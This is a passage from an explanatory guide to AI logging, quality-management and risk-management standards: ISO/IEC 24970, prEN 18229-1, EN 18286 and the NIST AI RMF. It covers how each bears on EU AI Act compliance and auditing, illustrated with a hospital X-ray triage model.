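The clause on technical documentation is more useful to an auditor. It lists fourteen items, which apply where relevant. The provider must explain and justify its criteria for which events are relevant and which to log, the accuracy of its timestamps, and any limits due to memory or privacy. It must also specify its data structures and describe what happens when logging fails, for example because the memory is full. The model might stop, overwrite the oldest entries or continue without a log. Each of these could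 cause trouble in an emergency department, and the documentation shows which one the provider chose.

A further subclause covers monitoring of the logging component itself. This matters because a log that has stopped recording can look much like one from a period with few events.

### What triggers an entry

Clause 7 divides logging triggers into three categories. The table's middle column follows the headings in the draft's contents list, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), from DIN, the German standards institute.

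| Category | Triggers | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes, transmission of user information | A radiographer submits a scan and the model returns a score |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, out-of-domain inputs, model drift, model development | A monitoring tool detects a child's X-ray going to a model trained on adults |
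| Human oversight | Interventions by users or operators | A radiologist moves a scan to the front of the queue |

An adversarial attack uses inputs altered to cause the model to make errors. Model drift is a decline in performance as the data a model receives in use diverge from its training data. Either can trigger a log entry only if something is checking for it. The hospital cannot log a fall in accuracy unless somebody compares the model's scores with later diagnoses.

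For human oversight, the draft uses terms from an ISO document on controllable AI systems, which distinguishes taking control from using it. In a partly automated car, for example, the driver's takeover is a transfer of control, and the first turn of the wheel is a separate action. If the log records them as one event, investigators may be unable to tell whether the car or the driver was in control just before a crash.

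### A sample log entry

The ISO/IEC draft names five components that a log entry can include. For the patient with the collapsed lung, the hospital's entry might look like this:

| Component | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 2026-10-25T02:14:07+02:00 |
| Source identifier | triage-server-2 |
| Event code | inference |
| Payload | image 48213; urgency score 0.12; queue: routine; model version 4.2 |
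| Severity | information |

The payload is the core data of the entry. In the sample, it includes the model version, but the draft's list of components does not. The hospital could therefore fill in all five components without recording the version, and be no better off than before.

The severity label could also mislead. The software ran normally, so the entry has the lowest severity, and an engineer who filters the log for warnings would miss the most important entry.

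Nine hours later a radiologist overrides the score, which creates a second entry at 10:14:07+01:00. European clocks went back an hour that night, so without the offsets at the end of the timestamps, the wait would appear to be eight hours. The draft recommends ISO's standard date format and provides for another way to determine the time zone if the timestamp omits it. An investigator can connect the override to the original score only if both entries contain the same image number.

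Clause 8 divides the information to log into required and recommended items. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, lists error codes and messages, severity and impact levels, and the steps taken to handle an error, such as retries, fallbacks and escalation. It also lists timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. Most of this helps to diagnose a malfunction. ISO's definition of an error is broad enough to include a wrong urgency score, but the software cannot report an error it cannot detect, so the radiologist's override may be the only sign of it in the log.

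Annex A gives an example information model, including a table of event models. Organisations can adapt it, and the annex sets no requirements.

### Storage and access

According to VDE, clause 9 says organisations must keep logs required by a law or regulator in persistent storage with secure backups, but they need not keep every log indefinitely. A governance scheme, a set of rules the organisation has officially adopted, determines who may read, write or delete logs. Measures against tampering come mainly from the security standards.

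Third parties may access the logs only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them. This presumably applies to outside auditors, who have to keep evidence for their findings. A hospital and its auditor should therefore agree before the audit on which log extracts the auditor may keep and for how long.

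### What the European draft adds

ISO and CEN have cooperated since 1991 under the Vienna Agreement, which is meant to stop them from developing the same standard in parallel. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) calls ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 the clearest example of this cooperation in the AI Act programme. The ISO standard supplies the technical specification, and the European standard connects it to the law.

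CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, incorporates some or all of ISO/IEC 24970 into its own requirements by reference. An annex maps the European standard to provisions of the Act, which would support a presumption of conformity if the Commission later cites the standard.

The European text also specifies who has to act. In the ISO/IEC draft, an "AI provider" is any organisation that offers products or services that use AI, which would include the hospital. Under the Act and prEN 18229-1, the hospital is normally a deployer and the vendor is the provider. If a contract assigns logging to "the provider" without specifying which definition applies, each side could expect the other to keep the log.

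The CEN-CENELEC draft is much more specific about traceability than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. According to a note under its definition, traceability for the purposes of Article 12 means that a provider or authority can use the logs to verify that the system was operating in conformity with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. It would be hard to verify the version without recording it. The draft also has a subclause on events that indicate potential substantial modifications, which would presumably include an engineer replacing a model without announcing it.

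An "event" in the draft can be an expected change that does not happen. If the hospital expects a radiologist to open every scan within four hours, a scan still unopened after four hours is an event. To log it, the system needs to have the four-hour limit and check scans against it.

The provider must decide how much traceability the system needs, based partly on the hazardous situations it has identified. The first question in the draft's table is whether any associated harm would be irreversible. If so, logs must be kept until the harm can be identified and attributed. For a tumour that the model missed, this could take years, far longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

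The draft requires less detail about when biometric systems are in use. It defines operational use as a continuous period during which the system is active and identifying people, so a camera that ran without interruption from Monday to Friday would seem to need only one start time and one end time.

### Different logs for different systems

Because the events to log depend on the provider's own risk assessment, similar products can have very different logs. Suppose Company A and Company B both sell X-ray triage models. Company A regards missed collapsed lungs as its main risk, so it logs every score along with the radiologist's eventual finding. Company B is more concerned about outages, so it logs errors, response times and restarts. Each can justify its choice, but a regulator who wants to know which model misses more urgent cases can calculate the miss rate only for Company A's model.

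Two companies may record the same event differently, since ISO/IEC 24970 does not impose a fixed schema. Severity 1 could mean an emergency at one company and a routine message at the other. An auditor comparing their products has to translate both logs into a common format, and may have to redo the work when either company changes its software.

BSI's *AI system logging*, an early proposal for a logging standard written around the November 2022 draft of the AI Act, would have avoided some of this. It called for defined log formats with machine-readable schemas, possibly with an open source library. AI auditors and a prospective notified body (an organisation that assesses products under EU law) had reported problems with the definitions of metrics, the transmission of technical material and the traceability of machine learning models. The proposal stated that "Logging based on the actual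 risks is not possible" and recommended a common format that companies could extend. ISO/IEC 24970 takes nearly the opposite approach, with events chosen by risk and an information model that is only an example.

Flexibility has advantages, though. A system that analyses live video cannot sensibly log in the same way as one that scores forty loan applications a day. Logging also takes up storage and can slow a system down. The ISO/IEC draft allows the logging frequency to change with circumstances, for example to rise during a cyberattack. Its introduction also states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. A detailed schema from 2022 might well have had no field for one AI system handing a decision to another, which the 2025 draft lists as a source of log data.

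The lack of a schema matters less to an auditor who examines only one system. The provider has to document and justify its criteria, so the auditor can compare the risk assessment with the log and object if a serious risk has no corresponding events.

It is harder to decide what to log for risks nobody has foreseen. One purpose of Article 12 is to reveal situations in which a system presents a risk, but according to a note in the CEN-CENELEC draft, the provider may not have identified these risks before putting the system on the market. If nobody considered that the X-ray model might do badly on patients with pacemakers, the log may contain nothing that would let an investigator find those patients. The draft has a subclause on continually reassessing which events to log, which would help with later patients but cannot add missing information to old entries.

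Both problems would be smaller if systems that produce individual results had to log at least the time, the model version, a reference to the input, and the output. Article 12 already sets a minimum of this kind for biometric identification.

### Logging and privacy

A reference to the input can also identify a person. Under the data minimisation principle in EU data protection law, organisations should process only the personal data they need for their purpose, but an investigator may need details that nobody expected to matter.

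The hospital needs the image number in its log to find the score of the patient who waited nine hours. But the number also lets anyone who can read the log and look up image numbers find out who had a chest X-ray and how urgent the model rated it. Replacing the number with a code and storing the key elsewhere under tighter access is probably the best compromise, but it does not make the log anonymous. The note on de-identification in the ISO/IEC draft describes changing data so that nobody can identify individuals "directly or indirectly", and the hospital could still identify patients with the key.

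Free text is more difficult. A customer asking the furniture retailer's chatbot for a refund might say she is returning a mattress because of an illness. The retailer could log only the request type and the chatbot's decision, but an auditor could then tell only that the chatbot refused the refund, not whether it ignored a good reason.

Logs also contain information about staff. Recording which radiologist overrode a score makes the decision traceable to a person, but also lets a manager count each radiologist's overrides. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires the log to identify the people who verified a result. For other systems, VDE's phrase "where privacy permits" leaves much more to the organisation's judgement. If the organisation leaves a gap in the log for privacy reasons, it has to explain and justify the gap in the technical documentation, so an auditor can at least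 examine the reasoning.

Retention raises the same conflict. The European draft calls for long retention where harm is irreversible, while data minimisation favours early deletion and data protection law can override the Act's six-month minimum. A hospital might delete most of the payload after a year and keep only the score, the model version and a coded reference. Keeping full entries only for cases in which a doctor had corrected the model would be a mistake, because it would exclude missed tumours that nobody has corrected yet.

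### Status in December 2026

ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage by early June 2026, according to Smith. The project page for DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed it as unfinished in mid-November, and a European catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still showed it as a final draft on 5 December.

The public enquiry on prEN 18229-1 ran from 28 May to 27 July 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The listing for the CEN-CENELEC draft gives February 2025 as the due date for that stage, so the enquiry started about fifteen months late. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, according to the same listing. The Commission has not cited prEN 18229-1 or ISO/IEC 24970 in the Official Journal, and following them does not yet give a provider a presumption of conformity.

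Such delays contributed to the postponement of the Act's high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, names the late preparation of standards as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected. If CEN and CENELEC keep to the planned date, providers will have about six months between publication and December 2027, when the logging duty starts to apply to the first group of high-risk systems. The Commission would also have to review and cite the standard in that time. Meanwhile, providers can design their logs from the drafts, but they will have to show with their own evidence that those logs satisfy Article 12.

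## EN 18286: the European quality management standard with legal effect

Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to run a documented quality management system, and EN 18286 describes how to build one. A provider that follows the standard can claim a presumption of conformity, which neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the logging drafts offer. The presumption covers only the duties listed in Article 17(1) and one sentence of Article 11. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, calls EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the Act. Its claim that the standard "changes everything" overstates the legal effect.

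### From request to citation

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. In September 2024 the two bodies reported significant delays. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) then replaced the first request with one that matched the final law, and gave them until 31 August 2025, about ten weeks. By that date EN 18286 had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies circulate a draft for comment.

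In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures they called exceptional, to deliver the main standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two shortcuts. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them for final comments. A draft that did well at the enquiry stage could also skip the formal vote, with any comments held over for the next version.

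Both shortcuts save time by reducing the chances to object. A small group of active experts is likely to favour organisations that can pay someone to attend every meeting. Skipping the vote is more serious. If a trade union pointed out during the enquiry that a draft overlooked a risk to workers, the standard could still take legal effect with that flaw, even if the committee agreed. CEN-CENELEC answered that the measures were temporary, that every draft would still go to the working groups and to an open enquiry, and that no European AI standards work had ever involved so many stakeholders. This shows that people could comment, but it doesn't help those whose comments arrive too late to change the text.

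EN 18286 seems to have gone through a formal vote anyway. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith. The iTeh Standards catalogue shows a vote on formal approval closing on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July. EN 18286 became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

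### Quality as compliance with the law

In ISO 9001, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), instead defines quality as the "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements", and a note explains that this means compliance with the AI Act. An X-ray model that radiologists love would therefore be of poor quality if it didn't keep the logs the Act requires. Smith writes that this definition surprises many people who are new to regulatory quality systems.

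The definition follows from the nature of the AI Act, which, like the EU's rules on toys or machinery, sets conditions that a product must meet before sale. The legislature has already decided to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so the provider can't choose its own aims as it could under ISO/IEC 42001. Its quality objectives must be measurable goals for meeting the law. "Risk" means the probability and severity of harm to people, property or the environment, so the term doesn't cover a provider's lawsuits or lost sales.

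EN 18286 also has no equivalent of the Statement of Applicability. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an X-ray vendor could leave out the control on event logs if it gave a good reason. Smith explains that a harmonised standard may not let vendors choose freely from a list of controls in this way. The vendor's compliance strategy must address the legal requirements, including record-keeping, however the vendor assesses its own risks.

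The European draft is less strict than ISO/IEC 42001 about internal audits. ISO/IEC 42001 requires them at planned intervals, whereas the draft requires only reviews of the quality management system, which "should" take account of any internal and external audits. A provider could apparently follow the draft without ever auditing itself. Companies that already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have internal audits in place and would be unwise to drop them, since an annex to the draft maps the clauses of one standard to the other and they can reuse much of their existing paperwork.

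### What the provider has to do

The requirements below are those of the October 2025 draft. The published edition numbers some clauses differently.

The X-ray vendor first lists the AI systems that its quality management covers and their legal requirements. It then writes a regulatory compliance strategy, which must cover how it will meet the Act's essential requirements, including risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity. The strategy must also cover how the vendor will handle data, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Top management assigns the responsibilities, and a specific role must be accountable for the risk management system. The vendor may outsource work but remains responsible for it.

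**Documents.** The vendor needs one set of quality management system documents for all its products and separate technical documentation for each product. The common set must be "written for an audience of auditors", in an official EU language, and under version control. On integrity, the draft repeats ISO/IEC 42001's vague requirement that documents be adequately protected, but it is stricter about retention. Documents about an AI system must remain available for at least the system's lifetime, and Article 18 of the Act separately requires providers to keep the main ones for ten years after placing the system on the market.

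**Life cycle.** The vendor has to turn the law into requirements that its engineers can test. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which the vendor might define as detecting at least 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs in a test set from five hospitals. The draft requires test plans to include numerical limits or some other verifiable measure, and the vendor must complete validation before the product goes on sale. The draft does not specify whether 95 is enough, but an auditor can check that the vendor reached its own figure and ask how the vendor chose it.

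**Data and suppliers.** The vendor needs procedures for everything it does with data before it sells a system, including collection, labelling, filtering, storage and retention. When it retires a system, it must specify how it will destroy or archive the data, and it must keep anything it still needs to show compliance. The draft does not list provenance by name. The Act's rules on the origin of training data are in Article 10, for which CEN and CENELEC are preparing a separate standard. The vendor must keep data, models and services from suppliers under the control of its quality management system and keep records of how it verified them.

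The draft's rules on versions do the most for traceability, which it defines as the ability to trace the history of the AI system. The vendor must have procedures to identify each version of a product, link it to its instructions, technical documentation and test evidence, and trace it to every company in the supply chain that received it. The draft only recommends, with the word "should", that the version also be linked to the particular model and datasets inside. A vendor could therefore number the whole product 4.2 and keep no direct link from that number to the model file.

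The rules on modifications partly close that gap. The vendor must identify, document and review every change to a system, including unintended ones, and must keep technical documentation that reflects all versions. If one of the vendor's engineers replaced the hospital's model without telling anyone, the vendor would break this rule even if nobody was hurt. If a hospital employee did it, EN 18286 would not normally apply, because the hospital is a deployer. But a deployer that makes a substantial modification can become a provider under the Act, with all of a provider's duties.

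Requiring a new assessment for every update would be impractical for models that continue to learn after sale. The provider can therefore describe planned changes in advance, including the test methods, the limits within which the model may change and the cumulative effect of several updates. Under Article 43(4), a planned change that the provider covered in its initial assessment does not count as a substantial modification, so it does not require a new assessment.

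Monitoring must continue from the time the product goes on the market until nobody uses it. It must be active, so the provider can't just wait for complaints. Under the draft, providers are to implement logging "as appropriate" and can find more information in ISO/IEC 24970. If the model runs on the hospital's own machines, the instructions for use must state what the hospital should monitor, where this is necessary to reduce risk.

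Providers must report a serious incident once they find a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonably plausible one. The latest dates are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other cases. If software that ranks emergency calls sends an ambulance too late and the caller dies, the provider has at most ten days, although it may send an incomplete report first. (For AI in medical devices, Article 73 leaves most of this reporting to the existing medical device rules.)

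### What Annex ZA covers

Under the Commission's request, each harmonised standard must contain an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the provisions of the law. In EN 18286 this is Annex ZA, which sets the limits of the presumption of conformity.

| Provision of the AI Act | Within the presumption? | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1) | Yes | The elements of the quality management system, points (a) to (m) |
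| Article 11(1), first sentence | Yes | Drawing up technical documentation before sale and keeping it up to date |
| Rest of Article 11 | No | What the documentation must show and contain |
| Article 17(2) | No | Scaling the system to the size of the provider |
| Article 17(3) and (4) | No | Combining it with quality rules in other EU laws; special rules for financial institutions |
| Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15 | No | Risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

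EN 18286 covers only part of Article 11. It lets a vendor presume that it has met its duty to have technical documentation and keep it current, but not that the documentation contains the information listed in Annex IV of the Act. A vendor could therefore keep its documentation up to date and still fail to comply with Article 11 because required information is missing. The European Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC to cover Article 11 fully, particularly through the quality management standard, so other standards will have to cover the rest.

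Leaving out Article 17(2) matters mostly to small companies. The Act lets a provider scale its quality management to its size, provided it keeps the necessary rigour. A company with six employees that merges several procedures into one may well comply with the law, but it cannot rely on the presumption to show that it kept enough rigour. The European Union's July 2026 amendment is also meant to let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, which the Act originally allowed only for the smallest ones. A company that takes this option and departs from EN 18286 would have to justify its system without the presumption.

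Even for Article 17(1), the draft annex covered the duty to include a risk management system only if that system complies with Article 9, and following EN 18286 does not in itself prove that it does. The draft annex also listed Article 72, on monitoring after sale, as covered. In the published standard, the presumption of conformity covers monitoring only as part of the quality management system described in Article 17(1).

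The presumption can also be rebutted, and authorities can still ask questions, as the law firm CMS notes in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. If the vendor has a good procedure for recording model changes but an inspector finds three unrecorded changes, the vendor has not followed the standard and the presumption does not help it. The presumption would end if the Commission removed EN 18286 from the list in the Official Journal.

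### Proving the rest, including logging

Suppose an authority asks the vendor to show that its X-ray model meets Article 12, on automatic logging. Conformity with EN 18286 shows that the vendor has a process for choosing and documenting its logging measures, but not that the log works. To show that, the vendor would need a list of the recorded events and the risks that led it to choose those events, test results showing that the system records them automatically, and probably some sample logs from which an outsider could spot a risky situation or a substantial modification.

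Under the draft of EN 18286, a provider can meet each essential requirement through harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. If it uses other standards or its own solution, it must name in its technical documentation the requirements that harmonised standards or common specifications do not fully cover, justify the measures it used and give objective evidence that they work.

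Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. Article 41 allows them when, for example, the standards bodies deliver late or their text does not meet the request. They carry the same presumption as a harmonised standard, but a provider that does not follow them has to justify that its alternative is at least equivalent. The Commission may find this option useful for logging, because its request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the planned publication of prEN 18229-1. If it wants the work to keep a formal basis, it will have to extend the request, replace it or write its own specifications.

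### Who checks before sale

Most providers of high-risk AI assess their own compliance. Article 43 lets a company that sells software for scoring loan applicants or screening job candidates use "internal control", verifying for itself that its quality management system meets Article 17 and that its technical documentation shows compliance. The company then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. No outsider has to examine the records before launch, so the first independent review may take place during an investigation after something has gone wrong.

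Biometric systems can face a stricter assessment. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the essential requirements may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. Otherwise, it must use a notified body, which examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and continues to supervise the system afterwards. Applying EN 18286 alone doesn't give the provider that choice, because the standard covers almost none of those requirements. Companies that sell face recognition therefore have a commercial reason to want the remaining standards soon.

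AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment required by that law. The X-ray vendor would normally deal with a notified body for medical devices, and can add the Article 17 requirements to its existing quality system. According to the European Union's amendment, AI inside a product does not automatically need an outside assessment if the product's own law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead.

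The amendment also allows notified bodies from these other fields to assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the AI duties for such products begin. Once it ends, notified bodies will need a designation under the AI Act to do this work, and a shortage of designated bodies could delay products even when their makers have met all their obligations.

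### Powers, fines and dates

After a product goes on sale, national market surveillance authorities oversee it. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must hand over the documentation that shows compliance and any automatic logs under its control. Article 74 gives authorities access to the training, validation and test data where they need it, and to the source code if testing and other checks have not been enough. If a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, authorities can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it.

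The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems. The European Union's amendment gives it exclusive competence, with exceptions, over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. The Commission also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office can request information, inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines. If a national authority asks the Office to act on a system the Office supervises, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

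Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a vendor with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A vendor that edited its logs before handing them over would risk this second fine even if the original logs had shown nothing wrong.

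The Act's quality management duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as scoring loan applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products like medical devices. Until then, EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with duties that nobody can enforce, but the delay gives providers time to build a quality management system. Under Article 111, most AI systems already on the market when the duties begin come under them only if their design later changes significantly. A provider that wants to rely on this exemption will need a reliable record of which version it was selling when the duties began.

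### Who writes the standards and who can read them

CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and their members sell the standards. DIN (2026) sold its bilingual edition of the draft from €149.80, even while inviting the public to comment. Greece's standards body, ELOT, put the whole draft online. A bank can easily afford one document, but a small company or a patients' group may need half a dozen to understand what the law expects.

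Critics object to the price of the standards and their drafting by private bodies, and their objections have reached the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman can question how the Commission uses and supervises the standards bodies, but has no authority over CEN and CENELEC and can only make recommendations. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of two non-profit organisations that had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

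In its 2025 request, the European Commission acknowledged the ruling and stated that the public may seek access to the AI standards under the EU's rules on access to documents. This falls well short of publishing them, because a company has to apply for a text and wait, while the law it supports is free on EUR-Lex. Standards bodies get part of their income from sales, so if the standards were free, somebody else would have to pay for the drafting. The EU budget seems the obvious source of funding, since the AI Act relies so heavily on these standards.

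The Commission relies on supervision to address the question of who writes the standards. It required CEN and CENELEC to report every three months on how they had involved small companies and civil society, and asked public authorities to take part at every stage. It also checks each text before citing it. CEN-CENELEC points to a task group on inclusiveness, with workshops, surveys and newsletters. Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations on the committee, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. These organisations could comment on EN 18286, but only the national standards bodies could vote.

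The October 2025 draft partly supports the critics. Its annex on consulting people whose rights an AI system may affect is only guidance, and the main text says providers "should consider" such consultation. An example beneath one of these clauses calls it "essential" to consult workers when developing a system to recruit or manage them. Examples in standards are not binding, so a provider that consulted no workers could still conform to the draft.

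## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its 2026 revision

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is free to obtain and generally voluntary for companies. Version 1.0 came out in January 2023, eleven months before ISO/IEC 42001, and covers much of the same ground, including policies, risk assessment, testing and incidents. The two differ most in their wording, as ISO/IEC 42001 lists what an organisation "shall" do, while the AI RMF describes the results an organisation should see if it manages its AI risks well.

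### Four functions and 72 outcomes

The core of the framework is a list of 72 short statements, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts into 19 categories under four functions. Govern covers the organisation as a whole, including its policies, responsibilities, training and suppliers. The other three deal with particular AI systems. Under Map, staff establish what a system is for, whom it may affect and what could go wrong. Under Measure, they test and monitor it for those risks. Under Manage, they decide whether to go ahead, treat the most serious risks first and respond when something fails.

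At the hospital with the X-ray model, Govern would include making someone responsible for it. Under Map, staff would record that the model is meant for adults and that missing a collapsed lung is among its worst errors. Under Measure, they would compare its scores with radiologists' findings, and under Manage, they would set up a procedure for switching it off. NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and then Map, but they may perform the functions in any order.

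Each statement, which NIST calls an outcome, describes a state of affairs. Govern 1.1, for example, reads "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented" and contains no "shall". Organisations may select the outcomes that suit them, and NIST adds that the actions under them "do not constitute a checklist". An ISO auditor would treat the hospital's failure to carry out any internal audit as a nonconformity. But if a consultant finds that the hospital has no list of its AI systems, which Govern 1.6 calls for, it can reply that it did not select that outcome.

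A companion document, the AI RMF Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome. Like the framework, it is voluntary. For Govern 1.6, the Playbook suggests putting a named person or team in charge of the inventory, listing at least the high-risk systems, and storing links to source code and incident plans. A good inventory should let staff quickly find out when a model was last refreshed, which the hospital could not have done on the night its patient waited nine hours.

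### Why NIST made it voluntary and flexible

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework, but NIST could choose how specific to make it. An appendix to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists the aims that guided the drafting. The framework was meant to offer a "catalog of outcomes and approaches" instead of uniform requirements. It was also meant to support innovation, suit any AI technology and work under any country's laws.

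The main argument for this flexibility is that acceptable risk depends on how a system is used. An error rate of 2% might be fine for film recommendations but disastrous for drug doses, so NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, subject to applicable laws and sector rules. NIST also found no consensus on how to measure AI risk reliably. A fixed threshold in 2023 could have tied organisations to a poor metric, two months after ChatGPT's release changed what most people meant by AI.

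These are good reasons not to set thresholds, but NIST could still have listed a few items that every record should contain, such as the model version. The same objection applies to ISO/IEC 42001.

NIST warns that using the framework will not by itself create the accountability or incentives that risk management needs. In 2023 it also left it to future work to determine whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy, and encouraged users to evaluate this themselves. Companies that adopt the framework may therefore have little evidence that it will help.

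### Outcomes that concern records and review

About half of the 72 outcomes call for the organisation to document something. None mentions logs, version numbers or how long to keep records. The word "integrity" appears only in Map 2.3, where "scientific integrity" concerns matters such as experimental design and data selection.

| Subject | Outcome | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| System inventory (Govern 1.6) | It has the means to inventory its AI systems, with resources that match its risk priorities | Which systems to list and what to record about each |
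| Tests (Measure 2.1) | It documents its test sets, metrics and tools | How much detail to give and how long to keep it |
| Monitoring (Measure 2.4) | It monitors the system and its components in production | What to watch, how often, and whether to save the results |
| Independent review (Measure 1.3) | Internal experts who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both take part in regular assessments | Whom to choose and what to show them |
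| Transparency and accountability (Measure 2.8) | It examines and documents the related risks | What to do about them |
| Security (Measure 2.7) | It evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience | Which safeguards to use |

Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring but not for keeping the results, so a hospital could follow it by having an employee watch a dashboard without saving anything. Measure 3.1 calls for documentation to help track risks over time, but a record such as a chart of monthly error rates would not show which model scored a particular patient.

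Measure 1.3, the outcome on independent review, is easy to achieve. NIST accepts "internal experts" in place of "independent assessors", so a programmer from a hospital's billing department could review the hospital's X-ray model. Reviewers need only be "involved", which could mean attending one meeting. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST writes that independent review can reduce bias and conflicts of interest, and that the people who verify and validate a system should ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it. A customer whose supplier cites Measure 1.3 should ask which records the reviewers saw and whether they could report a problem to someone outside the development team.

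Measures 2.7 and 2.8 both refer to matters "as identified in the map function". If the hospital never identified the risk of not knowing which model produced a score, Measure 2.8 gives it no reason to examine that risk. An auditor should therefore begin by checking the Map records for missing risks. Public incident reports are useful for this, and Map 5.1 lists them as one source for estimating how likely and how serious an impact is.

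Measure 1.1 is more helpful because it calls for the organisation to document the risks that it will not or cannot measure. If the vendor records that it could not test the model on patients with pacemakers because it had no X-rays from them, the hospital knows to be careful. Without that record, the hospital can't tell whether the vendor tested the model on those patients and found no problem or never thought of them.

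NIST distinguishes transparency ("what happened" in a system) from explainability ("how") and interpretability ("why"). Traceability mostly helps with transparency. In the chapter on trustworthiness, NIST says that recording the provenance of training data, and attributing a system's decisions to particular parts of that data, can help with both transparency and accountability. Neither practice is among the framework's 72 outcomes. Attribution would have been hard to ask for, because a single output of a large neural network may depend slightly on millions of training examples, but provenance would have been much easier to include.

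The framework lists the usual security aims of confidentiality, integrity and availability. It names data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, as one of the threats. NIST refers readers to its general security guidance for safeguards, and the detailed controls are in SP 800-53.

Two outcomes under the Manage function would have helped with the unrecorded update. Manage 3.2 calls for regular monitoring of pre-trained models that an organisation builds on, and Manage 4.1 calls for a monitoring plan that includes change management. A hospital that had achieved Manage 4.1 would at least have had a procedure for replacing the model, and the engineer would have had to bypass it to make the update unrecorded.

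### Turning an outcome into an audit criterion

Measure 2.1 reads in full: "Test sets, metrics, and details about the tools used during TEVV are documented." TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The X-ray vendor could arguably achieve this outcome with one page stating that it tested the product on 500 images, measured accuracy and used a common software package. An auditor needs something more definite, for example:

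> For every model version released to customers in 2026, the vendor holds a test record completed before release. The record lists the model file's checksum, the test set version, the testing software, and each metric with its result and pass mark. Nobody can alter an approved record without leaving a trace.

The test sets, metrics and tools in the criterion come from NIST. The auditor added the period and applied the criterion to each version, since a record for the product in general could be three updates old. The auditor also added the deadline, because a vendor that writes its test record after release already knows which result it needs. The checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, shows that the vendor tested the same file it shipped, which a version number can't show because two different files can have the same number.

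To apply the criterion, the auditor takes the list of releases from the system that sends updates to customers, because the folder of test reports omits untested versions. Suppose the vendor made twelve releases and has eleven test records, but one record is dated two days after the release and the checksum in another does not match the file that customers received. Nine of the twelve releases then meet the criterion.

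The vendor may have a reasonable explanation for the mismatch, such as compressing the file after the test to make it run faster. The auditor must then decide whether compression could change the scores enough to require a new test. The auditor also needs a rule for how many exceptions are acceptable, which Measure 2.1 does not provide.

NIST does not set the pass mark either, so the auditor has to use the vendor's, as under EN 18286, and should check when the vendor set it. If the vendor lowered it from detecting 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs to detecting 90 the week before a release, the auditor should ask why, even if the record is otherwise perfect.

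The auditor invented most of this criterion, and the vendor could rightly object to that, so the two sides have to agree on the criterion before the audit. They can do this through the framework's profiles, which adapt it to a particular use, sector or organisation. A "current profile" describes how an organisation manages AI risk now, and a "target profile" describes the outcomes it wants to reach. If the vendor's managers approve the criterion as part of their target profile, the auditor is checking the vendor against its own commitment. A hospital could also put the criterion in its purchase contract. NIST prescribes no template for profiles, so two vendors' targets may be hard to compare.

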